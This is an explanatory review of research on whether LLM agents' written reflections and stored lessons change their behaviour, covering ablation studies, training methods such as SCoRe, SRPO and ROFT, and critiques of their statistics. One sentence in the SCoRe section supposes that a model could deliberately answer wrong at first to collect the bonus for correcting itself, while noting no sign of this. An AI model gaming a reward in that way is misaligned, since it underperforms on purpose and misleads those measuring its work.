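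The experimenters emptied, corrupted or replaced the lessons. They also damaged the trajectories by emptying them, shuffling their steps or substituting trajectories from unrelated tasks.

Agents depended heavily on the trajectories, at least when acting in an environment. With Qwen3-235B, G-Memory solved 78.4% of ALFWorld's household tasks. Its success rate fell to 47.8% when unrelated trajectories replaced the curated ones, but stayed at 77.6% when symbols replaced the lessons. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the trajectories that the agents had collected themselves lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using ExpeL, answered 53 of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly with intact lessons and between 47 and 56 with damaged ones. The contrast between trajectories and lessons also appeared in six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

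The agents might have ignored the lessons because the trajectories already contained everything useful. ReasoningBank can be used to test this because it supplies only lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four groups of WebArena tasks. Corrupting them, replacing them or filling them with symbols made little difference, and sometimes the agent did slightly better. These changes also had little effect on two Qwen3 models and Gemini 3 Pro. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the lessons help, but perhaps because of superficial features such as the presence of a block of text.

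### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues first blame the lessons, which are often vague or unsuited to the task. They examined tasks that the agent solved without ReasoningBank's lessons but failed with them. On shopping tasks, 79% of these failures with Qwen3-32B and 45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash occurred because the agent got distracted from the user's goal. In the rest, the agent relied on a wrong assumption about the page or jumped to a conclusion.

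In one example, a user asks for the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent with lessons types the search but never submits it. It sees unrelated products, uses a lesson about what to do when results are missing, and reports that there are no Anker chargers. The agent without lessons presses Enter and finds several.

Another example is less convincing because the answer marked correct seems to be for the wrong year. The user asks about the refund for an order canceled in 2022. The agent with lessons reports $2,126.32 for an order from October 2022 and is marked wrong. The agent without lessons reports $365.42 for order 170 and is marked correct, but a different example in the paper dates order 170 to May 2023.

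The second proposed cause is that the model gives lessons little weight. Zhao and colleagues used a method based on integrated gradients to estimate how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output of Qwen3 models. Lessons had little influence in any layer, while the current trajectory dominated the later layers. But they measured this only right before the agent's final action, when a lesson about how to begin a search may no longer matter.

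The third is that some tasks don't require any experience. On two sets of 100 trivia questions that each require several facts, Qwen3-32B with ExpeL scored 62 on the first set and 48 on the second. With damaged lessons, it scored 63 to 65 and 44 to 47. Damaging the trajectories also made little difference, presumably because the model mostly relied on what it already knew.

### Why a damaged lesson can seem harmless

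The corruption test is weaker than it sounds. In the printed example, the original lesson advises looking up an exact name when search results conflict. The corrupted version replaces a few words with tags such as "[CORRUPTED_561]", but the advice is still easy to understand, so an agent could still follow it.

*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) found that false details in an agent's text memory did more damage than obvious noise. At the highest level of corruption, 40%, altered details reduced the agent's final recall from 76% to 60%, while random text left it at 76%. The experiment measured recall of facts rather than choice of actions, but it suggests that reversing a lesson's advice would be a better test than adding stray tags.

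Success rates can also hide changes in behavior when gains and losses cancel out, as in Zhang and Lin's APEX tests. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), an agent worked from a compressed digest of its history, and the experimenters replaced part of the digest with invented information in the same format. The agent then looked up information more often in all 20 runs, and 18% more often than an agent with no digest, but the number of execution steps did not change. The agent clearly reacted to the digest's content, even though that content was useless.

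These objections don't explain why irrelevant statements and symbols did about as well as ReasoningBank's real lessons. Those conditions contained no advice, so advice can't have caused whatever benefit remained. The introductory line telling the agent to use its experience may have helped, or the extra text may have given the model more room to compute. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025), a small Qwen model scored about 0.05 when it had to answer immediately, 0.30 when given a neutral marker or a symbol such as "%" as its instruction, and 0.40 when told to reflect. Meaningless symbols can therefore leave room for reasoning, although this experiment did not compare them with an ordinary prompt without symbols.

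Chance may also contribute. Each of the four WebArena groups contains 106 to 187 tasks, so a difference of three percentage points is only three to six tasks.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) gave three models working as coding agents an irrelevant passage about a woman who cooks dumplings, the sunny weather and a cat on a sofa, in place of records of verified experience. Across 444 attempts per model, all three had resolution rates 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than with no memory, though none of the differences was significant. The real records had produced gains. The passage was not matched to the records in length, but the result shows that adding a block of text does not by itself help every agent.

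### A reflection from the wrong problem

*SRPO* found that content matters a great deal, using an experiment in which the reflection never appears in the tested model's prompt. The method trains a model by having it act as its own teacher:

1. The model attempts a problem, learns the outcome and writes a reflection of two to five bullet points.
2. The program puts the reflection before the original problem. The model with this longer prompt is the teacher, and the same model with only the problem is the student.
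3. The student writes a new solution. For each token, the program calculates how probable the teacher would have found it.
4. Training makes the student more likely to write tokens that the teacher favors more than the student does, and less likely to write the others.

Let *T* be the teacher's probability for a token and *S* the student's. The token's score is

*r* = log *T* − log *S*.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is −0.69. The program subtracts the average score before updating the weights. A reflection that doesn't change the model's predictions produces scores near zero, so the student learns almost nothing from it.

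The controls change only the text given to the teacher. Mismatched reflections come from other problems, and the generic template is advice to verify each step, check edge cases and make sure the answer addresses the question. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 and WebShop.

| Text given to the teacher | AIME 2024 (%) | WebShop (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched reflection | 73.3 | 64.7 | 92 |
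| Generic template | 67.8 | 57.2 | 85 |
| Outcome only | 67.2 | 56.8 | 12 |
| Matched reflection, bullet points reordered | 66.8 | 56.1 | 92 |
| Mismatched reflection | 66.5 | 55.8 | 92 |
| Matched reflection, words shuffled | 66.2 | 55.4 | 92 |
| No reflection | 65.8 | 54.2 | 0 |

The conditions ranked in the same order on both benchmarks. Mismatched reflections were barely better than none, so the extra text did not produce the gain. The template produced a little over a quarter of the full improvement on each benchmark, and the rest required a reflection on the problem at hand.

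The decimals in the mathematics result overstate its precision. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the lead of matched over mismatched reflections is about two problems, averaged over five runs. The similar result on WebShop makes it less likely that this lead is due to luck.

Reordering the reflection's bullet points removed nearly all the benefit, even though each point remained intact. This is hard to explain, since a reader could usually follow a handful of them in any order. *SRPO* attributes the effect to the loss of coherent reasoning. If the reflection worked mainly by supplying facts about the problem, reordering should have done much less damage.

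In the baseline, which has no reflection, the teacher and student have the same prompt, so their probabilities should match and every score should be zero. Yet the baseline improved from 45.0% at the starting checkpoint to 65.8%, so it must have learned from something else, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

A matched reflection can also contain the solution. In one example, the problem is to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3). The reflection includes the base, 4, the height, 3, and the area, 6. Only the teacher receives this text, and it can then favor tokens that lead to 6. Some of the benefit attributed to the reflection's content may therefore come from worked answers rather than from diagnosing mistakes.

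The AIME score fell to 70.0% when reflections had more than ten bullet points, so more detail did not always help. Reflections written by a larger model gave 71.5%, slightly less than the smaller model's own reflections.

### Replaying one decision

Final scores can't show which lesson affected which action. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests lessons one at a time by returning to the decision each came from. After a task, the paper's system, Anchor, has the model pick up to five important steps, judge each as good or bad, and write a short lesson about it. Anchor then restores the exact prompt from that step and compares the probabilities of the available actions with and without the lesson. It does not carry out any action during this replay.

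Let *P*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* without the lesson, *Q*(*a*) its probability with the lesson, and *M*(*a*) the average of the two. The size of the shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

*J* = ½ Σ *P*(*a*) log₂[*P*(*a*)/*M*(*a*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*a*) log₂[*Q*(*a*)/*M*(*a*)].

This is 0 if the lesson doesn't change the probabilities and 1 bit if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. The direction of the shift is *Q*(*a*₀) − *P*(*a*₀), where *a*₀ is the action the agent originally took. It should be positive if that action was good and negative if it was a mistake.

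In one household task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a lamp, and it correctly began by going to a desk. A lesson that going to this desk leads to the target objects raised the probability of "go to" from 0.835 to 0.995, a shift of 0.074 bits. A second lesson, that the agent had already reached the desk and should check for the clock, lowered the probability of "go to" to 0.148 and made "look" the most likely choice. The second shift was five times as large and in the wrong direction, although both lessons came from successful visits to the same desk.

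Most of the 2,785 candidate lessons from ALFWorld had almost no effect on the agent's actions, but a few had large effects. Some lessons discouraged good actions or encouraged bad ones. Whether a lesson sounds like good advice is therefore a poor guide to its effect.

A small shift limits how much a lesson can help or harm at that decision. If *B* is the difference in value between the best and worst available actions, the expected value can change by at most

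*B*√(2 ln 2 · *J*).

At *J* = 0.01 bits, this is about 12% of *B*. The formula does not determine whether the change is good. Suppose an agent chooses each of two actions with 50% probability. A helpful lesson that raises the probability of the better action to 75% produces the same size of shift as a harmful lesson that lowers it to 25%.

The ALFWorld test probably misses some useful lessons because it measures only the first token of each action, usually the verb. If a lesson changes "go to drawer 2" into "go to desk 1", the measured shift is zero. The bound applies to complete actions, so a small shift in verbs doesn't prove that a lesson was useless. A lesson that supports an action the agent was already 99% likely to take also can't raise that probability much, but it might help in a less familiar situation.

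Anchor keeps a lesson only if the shift is large enough and passes a test of direction. Yin and colleagues then tested the stored lessons on 402 new ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3.5-27B.

| Lessons kept | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2 |
| All | 73.4 |
| Those that caused a large shift | 74.9 |
| Corrections of mistakes that passed both tests | 83.8 |
| Reinforcements of good actions that passed both tests | 86.8 |
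| Both kinds that passed both tests | 96.3 |

Selecting for size alone barely improved on keeping everything. Adding the test of direction gained another 21 points. These versions used the same extraction and retrieval system but kept different lessons, so the stored text mattered.

The next table compares complete systems on new tasks. The ALFWorld column shows the percentage of tasks solved. WebShop's mean score gives partial credit for products that meet some of the requirements.

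| Method | ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-14B | WebShop, Qwen2.5-14B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | WebShop, Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no memory | 46.3 | 41.8 | 61.2 | 46.0 |
| Reflexion | 67.2 | 25.2 | 91.8 | 48.2 |
| ExpeL | 62.7 | 53.9 | 82.8 | 55.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 53.5 | 59.1 | 80.4 | 62.7 |
| Anchor | 87.1 | 65.9 | 96.3 | 73.5 |

With the smaller model, Reflexion gained 21 points on ALFWorld and lost 17 on WebShop. With the larger one, it gained 31 on ALFWorld and 2 on WebShop. The systems differ in how they collect and retrieve notes, so we can't conclude from the table that bad advice caused the loss. But the results do show that the same reflection method can help on one task and greatly lower scores on another.

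A lesson that improves one decision may not improve the outcome of the whole task. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on tasks directly in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*. They grouped related lessons into blocks and randomly included or omitted each block on practice tasks. They estimated each block's effect from the difference in success between tasks with and without it.

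Across two memory systems, three models and three benchmarks, the average success rate was 54.1% with no playbook and 55.5% with the whole playbook. It was 53.8% when the agent chose which lessons to keep and 66.9% when lessons were selected by their measured effects. The agents had written useful lessons but could not reliably identify them.

### Naming the problem and acting on it

In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) separated the diagnosis in a reflection from the instruction that follows it. The model forecast whether deaths in an armed conflict over the next two weeks would exceed 130% of a recent baseline. Deaths exceeded that threshold in 65 of the 310 test cases, which came from five countries. The model reflected on its forecast before making a final one, so the experiment tested revision of the same answer rather than learning across attempts.

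In four of the six conditions, the model made a single forecast, reflected freely, answered five diagnostic questions, or answered those questions and also chose from a list of seven types of uncertainty. Any doubt in these conditions led to the same generic action. In the other two, the type of uncertainty determined the next instruction. For example, the model was told to compare sources if they conflicted, and to give more weight to recent events if the evidence was outdated. One of these two conditions used the model's own diagnosis, and the other used a type picked at random.

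The table shows F1, which combines the share of predicted escalations that happened with the share of actual escalations that the model predicted. The GPT-4o test did not include free reflection.

| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 0.278 | 0.028 |
| Free reflection | 0.297 | – |
| Five diagnostic questions | 0.296 | 0.272 |
| Questions and named uncertainty, same action | 0.304 | 0.304 |
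| Random type, corresponding action | 0.338 | 0.345 |
| Diagnosed type, corresponding action | 0.379 | 0.328 |

The diagnostic questions added nothing to free reflection, and naming the type of uncertainty added almost nothing. Nemkova and Indukuri conclude that a diagnosis helps only if it leads to a different action. Failing to act on a diagnosis would be another form of the knowing-doing gap.

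The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive at best. With Llama, random types did not differ significantly from generic reflection (*p* = 0.497), nor did diagnosed types differ significantly from random ones (*p* = 0.714). With GPT-4o, random types scored significantly higher than generic reflection (*p* = 0.025) and slightly higher than the model's own diagnoses. A specific instruction may therefore help even if the diagnosis behind it is arbitrary.

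F1 can also rise because a model predicts escalation more often. A program that predicted it in every case would score 0.347, higher than every score in the table except Llama's in the last condition. In that condition, Llama caught 68% of escalations, up from 38% with a single forecast, but its F1 and recall imply that only about 26% of its warnings were correct, up from 22%. Much of the improvement could come from instructions that made the model predict escalation more readily.

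The advantage did not carry over to 300 cases from 12 other countries. A single forecast scored 0.260, generic reflection 0.290 and the diagnosed version 0.280.

### Specific notes and general advice

The results may conflict because specific notes about the same problem give the model information it lacks, while general advice mostly tells it to do what it already does. *SRPO* supports this explanation, since it found that reflections on the right problem beat a generic template. Correct but generic advice was also the most common kind of unsuccessful reflection in that paper, at 42%. Renze and Guven's general advice likewise added little to a plain retry.

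The content of notes also mattered when agents wrote them in the middle of a task. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), agents trained to save notes in files lost their earlier context during long tasks and had to continue from those files. The experimenters copied each run at the first loss of context and continued it with the notes intact, erased, or replaced by notes of similar length from another task in the same environment. Erasing the notes cut average success by 14.1 points, and swapping them cut it by 11.5. In an online shop, erasing them lowered success by 29.4 points. However, the notes probably contained facts and records of progress as well as reflection.

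A memory that contains the answer to a task is much more likely to help, but it doesn't guarantee success. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) paired stored memories with tasks and compared results with and without each memory. The memory turned failure into success in 36.0% of pairs where it contained the answer, compared with 6.8% of matched pairs where it did not. Accuracy on the tasks whose answers were in memory rose from 11.5% without the memory to 46.0% with it.

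The explanation fits the experiments by Zhao and colleagues less well, because their agents relied on trajectories from similar tasks, not the same one. Those trajectories were specific in a different way. They showed exact commands, the order of steps and the environment's responses, which an abstract lesson leaves the agent to work out itself.

ReasoningBank's results are harder to explain this way. If its lessons only repeated what the model already did, removing them should not have lowered success. Removing them did lower it, while replacing them with irrelevant text preserved most of it. Redundancy can explain why damaging the lessons was harmless, but the drop after removal would have to come from losing the wording around them or from chance variation.

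General rules can also help if they contain information the model lacks. The ticket rule in Zhang and Lin's office simulation applied to many tasks, but agents often broke it until their memory included it. New information therefore matters more than whether a note is about the same problem, although notes about the same problem are more likely to contain it.

One of Anchor's lessons, for example, is that an agent heating an apple in ALFWorld should use the "heat" command without opening the microwave first. This would be bad advice in a real kitchen, and before reading the lesson the model gave "open" a probability of 0.935. Afterwards it gave "open" 0.005 and "heat" 0.988. The rule applies to any food the agent has to heat, but it had a large effect because it contradicted what the model would otherwise have done.

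## Can training make reflection change behavior?

Frozen models often write a sensible diagnosis and then fail to act on it. Developers can try to fix this with training in two ways. One is to train the model to write and use reflections better, so it still reflects while it works. This succeeds if reflecting helps the model more than it did before training. The other is to use reflections only during training, so that the model later behaves better with no reflection in its prompt. This succeeds if the model's unaided first attempts improve more than they would have with other training.

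Most of the methods below use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes the words in high-scoring attempts more probable. GRPO, a common version, compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is

*A* = (*R* − average *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*),

where *R* is its reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

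### Why copying corrections fails

The simplest way to teach a model to correct itself is to train it to imitate examples of its own successful corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The model answered each problem, was told that its answer might contain an error, and answered again without being told whether the first answer was right. The table shows percentages of the 500 test problems.

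| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| None, with Self-Refine's prompts | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus examples of keeping right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
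| The same, plus examples of keeping right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

One problem with imitation is that the examples contain the original model's errors, and the model starts to make different errors as training changes it. As training went on, the model corrected more of the errors in a fixed set of old answers but fewer of its own. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed the same pattern on programming. After imitation training, it repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of wrong programs written by another model, up from 47.3%. But revising its own programs on HumanEval lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

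The other problem is that the model can learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. The extreme case is the version that never changed a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one. Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts has the same problem. On the training problems, a model can score just as well by answering correctly the first time as by learning to correct itself, and it tends to learn to answer correctly the first time.

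### Rewarding the improvement

SCoRe, the method Kumar and colleagues propose, trains in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalizes the model if its first answers drift from the original model's. The model therefore can't raise its reward by giving better first answers, and has to learn to make useful changes to them.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

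*r*₁ + *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α = 2, two right answers earn 2 points and a successful correction earns 3. Two wrong answers earn nothing, and spoiling a right answer costs a point. A model that maximized this total could deliberately get its first answer wrong in order to correct it. There is no sign that this happened on the mathematics problems, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus. The bonus raised second-answer accuracy from 62.6% to 64.4%.

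Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because revising lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe-trained model's by 4.4. Much of that improvement comes from avoiding the loss, which depends on the prompt. With Self-Refine's prompts, the untrained model lost only one point. On these problems, SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. The trained model changed about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 30% for the original model, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from about 10% to 15%.

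Training improved error correction more on HumanEval, where the trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between the two attempts, while the original model's rose from 53.7% to 56.7%. On its second attempt, the trained model repaired 32% of its wrong programs, compared with 17% for the original.

Revision also seems to have been worth the extra computation. With 32 solutions per mathematics problem, a vote among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while splitting the 32 into 16 first answers and 16 revisions raised it by 10.5. Mirzaei had found no reliable advantage over sampling for untrained models using the same number of tokens, but Kumar and colleagues matched the number of solutions instead.

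Models trained with SCoRe do not write a separate reflection, however. In one example, the model has to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplies the numbers to get 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, without writing down what went wrong, it replaces 8 with its remainder, 1, and gets 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

### Rewarding only the reflection

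In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) trained models to write better reflections. As in Reflexion, the model reflected after a failure and tried again. If the second attempt succeeded, they used GRPO to reward only the reflection tokens.

They tested this on two tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. In function calling, the model has to pick the right software tool and fill in its parameters. In Countdown, it has to combine three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 76 from 4, 73, 4 and 23. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the ten trained models. The second-attempt columns include problems solved on the first attempt.

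| Model and task | First attempt before training | Second attempt before training | First attempt after training | Second attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B, function calling | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, function calling | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, function calling | 64.9 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
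| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 2.2 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 17.8 |

Accuracy after two attempts rose by an average of 9.0 points on function calling and 16.0 on Countdown. The trained Qwen2 7B beat an untrained model ten times its size, which scored 76.6% on function calling with a reflection and a retry. But Llama 3.2 3B could not learn to correct itself on function calling, and Bensal and colleagues left out several smaller models that struggled with the tasks.

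Most of the improvement appeared on the first attempt, before the model had written a reflection. First-attempt accuracy rose by an average of 7.8 points on function calling and 12.3 on Countdown, roughly four-fifths of the total gains. Training on reflections can therefore change behavior even when the model hasn't written one, because the same weights produce both the reflections and the answers.

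It is less clear that the reflections became more useful. In all ten cases, the second attempt fixed a larger share of the remaining failures than before training. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on Countdown, the share rose from 4% to 16%. But a model that has become better at a task would also fix more failures just by trying again, and the main experiments include no retries without a reflection. They also include no model rewarded directly for correct answers, so they can't show that rewarding the reflection works better than ordinary training.

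Scores on four general benchmarks, two of them in mathematics, hardly changed after training, which counts against Bensal and colleagues' suggestion that the training improves reasoning in general. Qwen2 1.5B's errors suggest a narrower improvement. Training reduced choices of the wrong tool from 33.9% to 21.3% of first attempts and formatting errors from 8.2% to 4.8%, while parameter errors stayed at 25.3%. A reflection on a failed call may name the right tool, so rewarding successful reflections could teach the model much the same thing as rewarding correct calls.

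### Training an agent alongside its lessons

*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined reinforcement learning with a store of lessons. After each attempt, the agent estimates how much of the task it completed and writes a lesson, which is added to the store. If the estimate exceeds the agent's best earlier success rate on that task, it adds to the agent's reward. During training, half of the attempts at each task include retrieved lessons in the prompt.

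The program ranks the lessons by

α · similarity + (1 − α) · (*u* + √(ln *N* / *n*)),

where *u* is a running average of success on attempts that used the lesson, *n* is the number of times the program has retrieved it, and *N* is the total number of retrievals. The last term favors lessons that the agent has seldom tried. The table shows what each part contributed for Qwen2.5 7B on WebShop, averaged over three runs.

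| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9 |
| GRPO with discounted rewards | 74.7 |
| Plus lessons chosen by similarity | 70.1 |
| Plus lessons chosen by similarity and past success | 69.5 |
| Plus lessons chosen by the full rule | 78.6 |
| Discounted rewards plus progress estimates, no lessons | 79.7 |

With discounting, a change in how training adds up the rewards, GRPO scored 74.7% without lessons and 78.6% with them, which leaves 3.9 points for the lessons. The standard deviations across runs were 2.7 and 1.6 points. The total gain over plain GRPO was 11.7 points, but discounting alone accounts for 7.8 of those. Lessons chosen by the simpler rules lowered the average score, though their results varied a lot between runs. As in Anchor's experiments, choosing which lessons to show mattered as much as having them.

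The full system reached 82.3% when training also rewarded the model for correctly judging whether its attempts had succeeded. Removing the lessons at test time lowered this to 77.1%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had largely absorbed the lessons into its weights. However, 77.1% is only 2.4 points above GRPO with discounted rewards, and the progress estimates could explain that difference. Given three attempts per task, the system solved 99.0% of tasks with or without lessons, but ordinary GRPO solved 97.1%.

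*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on the same shopping benchmark. Asking agents to estimate their progress before each action lowered success from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. Adding past attempts as examples, with progress estimates made after the outcome was known, raised success to 59.6% and 47.3%. A placebo version of the same examples, with random percentages and invented reasons, gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so real hindsight added only about two points. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with the placebo (16.0%) than with the real estimates (10.6%).

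They then trained agents to estimate their progress while acting and to revise those estimates afterwards. This raised success on the shopping tasks by 5.8 to 11.6 points over their baseline training, depending on model size. The agents had first learned the format from demonstrations that included reflections written by DeepSeek-V4, a much stronger model, so the method does not rely entirely on the agents' own reflections.

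### Learning from a retry and dropping the note

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* pursues the second aim more directly. The model fails, reflects and tries again, and training rewards the reflection and both attempts. If the second attempt succeeds, the model also learns to reproduce that complete attempt from the original task alone. *SRPO* instead trains a model toward the word probabilities of a teacher that has read a reflection.

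The tests used HotpotQA and two grid puzzles, FrozenLake and Sokoban, whose rules the model had to discover by playing. The table shows final reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The control that retried from the raw record had no reflections to store, so it is most comparable to the version that reflected but did not keep its reflections for later tasks.

| Model and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Full method | Reflection, no stored notes | Raw record instead of reflection |
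|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo 3 7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Reflection beat the raw record in all six cases, by 0.01 to 0.28. Both versions had access to everything that happened on the first attempt, so retained observations can't explain the difference. This is some of the best evidence that interpreting a failure in words improves training, although the results don't include margins of error. In the case with the largest total gain, Qwen3 on Sokoban, the version without reflections still rose from 0.06 to 0.59, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the second attempt and from copying successful retries.

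### Training on explanations alone

The methods above all reward or copy successful actions as well as training on reflections, except for Bensal and colleagues', which still uses success to decide which reflections to reward. Researchers led by Microsoft Research removed both elements. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, introduced Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning, or ROFT, which works as follows:

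1. The agent attempts a software task.
2. The same model reads a shortened record of the attempt, the final code changes and the test results. It writes four separate reflections, each naming an important decision, the evidence for or against it, any correction, and when the lesson applies.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write those reflections when given the same record.
4. The updated model attempts new tasks with no reflections in its prompt.

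If *h* is the record and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of a reflection, training minimizes the average of

−log *P*(*yⱼ* | *h*, *y*₁, …, *yⱼ*₋₁)

over all reflection tokens. The model never has to predict the actions in the record, and successful and failed attempts count equally. Nothing checks whether the explanation is true.

In one failed attempt, an agent tried to fix a Python library whose "session" setting conflicted with a database field of the same name. The agent renamed the setting in one function but missed the same conflict in another. In its reflection, it recommended checking related functions when an internal name might clash with a user's data. Training on this text makes the model better at explaining the mistake, and researchers hope it also makes the model less likely to repeat it.

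Light and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 767 tasks that it had sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They chose these tasks to favor GRPO, which works only when attempts earn different rewards. They then tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, and on the harder SWE-bench Pro, which has 731.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
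| Before training | 44.2 | 23.9 |
| GRPO, 40 updates | 48.0 | 25.3 |
| ROFT, 20 updates | 49.2 | 26.8 or 29.0 |

The September 2026 version gives ROFT's score on SWE-bench Pro as 26.8% in the abstract and 29.0% in the body. The body's count of 212 solved tasks matches 29.0%, but the discrepancy is unexplained. ROFT leads GRPO by 3.7 points if the score is 29.0%, but by only 1.5 if it is 26.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead is six tasks out of 500, which could easily be luck. A larger Qwen model with 9 billion parameters gave a similar result, scoring 58.8% with ROFT and 55.8% with GRPO.

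The savings in training time are clearer. ROFT reached 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified after 1.3 hours on eight GPUs, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%. But ROFT's success on the training tasks peaked after about 18 updates and then declined. Light and colleagues suspect that the reflections became repetitive as the model revisited familiar tasks.

### Is it the explanation or just more training?

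ROFT needs no teacher or reward, but it uses outside information. The record includes the files the agent read and the results of the tests it ran, and the standard version adds the final verdict and up to 3,000 characters of test output. Light and colleagues trained another model without the final verdict and that test output, and it also solved 246 of the 500 tasks. This model still received the results of tests the agent ran during its attempt, and the researchers had used the outcomes of earlier attempts to select the training tasks. The result therefore shows that the final verdict was unnecessary in the reflections, but not that a model can improve this way without feedback from its environment.

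Several comparisons on SWE-bench Verified bear on the harder question of whether the explanations matter or whether any further training on these records would help.

| What Qwen3.5-4B learned to produce | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 44.2 |
| Retries guided by reflections, as in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* | 45.6 |
| Critiques by another model, GPT-6 Luna | 46.0 |
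| Its own critiques and successful revisions | 46.8 |
| Its own attempts, collected before training | 47.0 |
| Reflections by a frozen copy of the original model on new attempts | 47.4 |
| Its own reflections, collected before training | 48.0 |
| Its own reflections, updated during training | 49.2 |

Training the model to imitate its own attempts, including the failures, raised its score by 2.8 points, compared with 5.0 for ROFT. But ROFT also used fresh attempts and reflections from the model as it improved. The closest comparison to imitation is the version of ROFT that used a fixed collection, and their scores differ by one point, or five tasks. A score on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so this comparison can't establish that training a model to explain its attempts helps more than training it to copy them.

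With eight reflections per attempt instead of four, and fewer attempts, the score after ten updates fell from 49.0% to 46.2%, below the score for imitation. Either small changes in the procedure can matter as much as the choice between explanations and actions, or the scores vary considerably by chance.

Better controls would change only the text that the model learns to write, keeping the records, number of tokens and update schedule the same. One model could learn summaries of what happened, with no assessment. Another could learn reflections from other attempts, as in *SRPO*'s mismatched condition, and a third could learn generic advice. Collecting new attempts throughout imitation training would remove the advantage ROFT gets from fresh data. Light and colleagues did not report any of these controls. Repeating each version with several random seeds would show how much of the remaining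 difference was due to chance.

### Tasks the model had never solved

If every attempt at a task fails, all of GRPO's advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. With ROFT, the model can still learn from explanations of the failures. Light and colleagues trained a separate model on each task, including three tasks that the original model had failed in all of its first 64 attempts. After 40 updates, the success rates on these three were 1.75% for a task from SymPy (a mathematics library), 3.29% for one from SymbiFlow (a hardware project), and 0.73% for one from Django (a web framework). The SymbiFlow rate rose to 4.49% after 60 updates.

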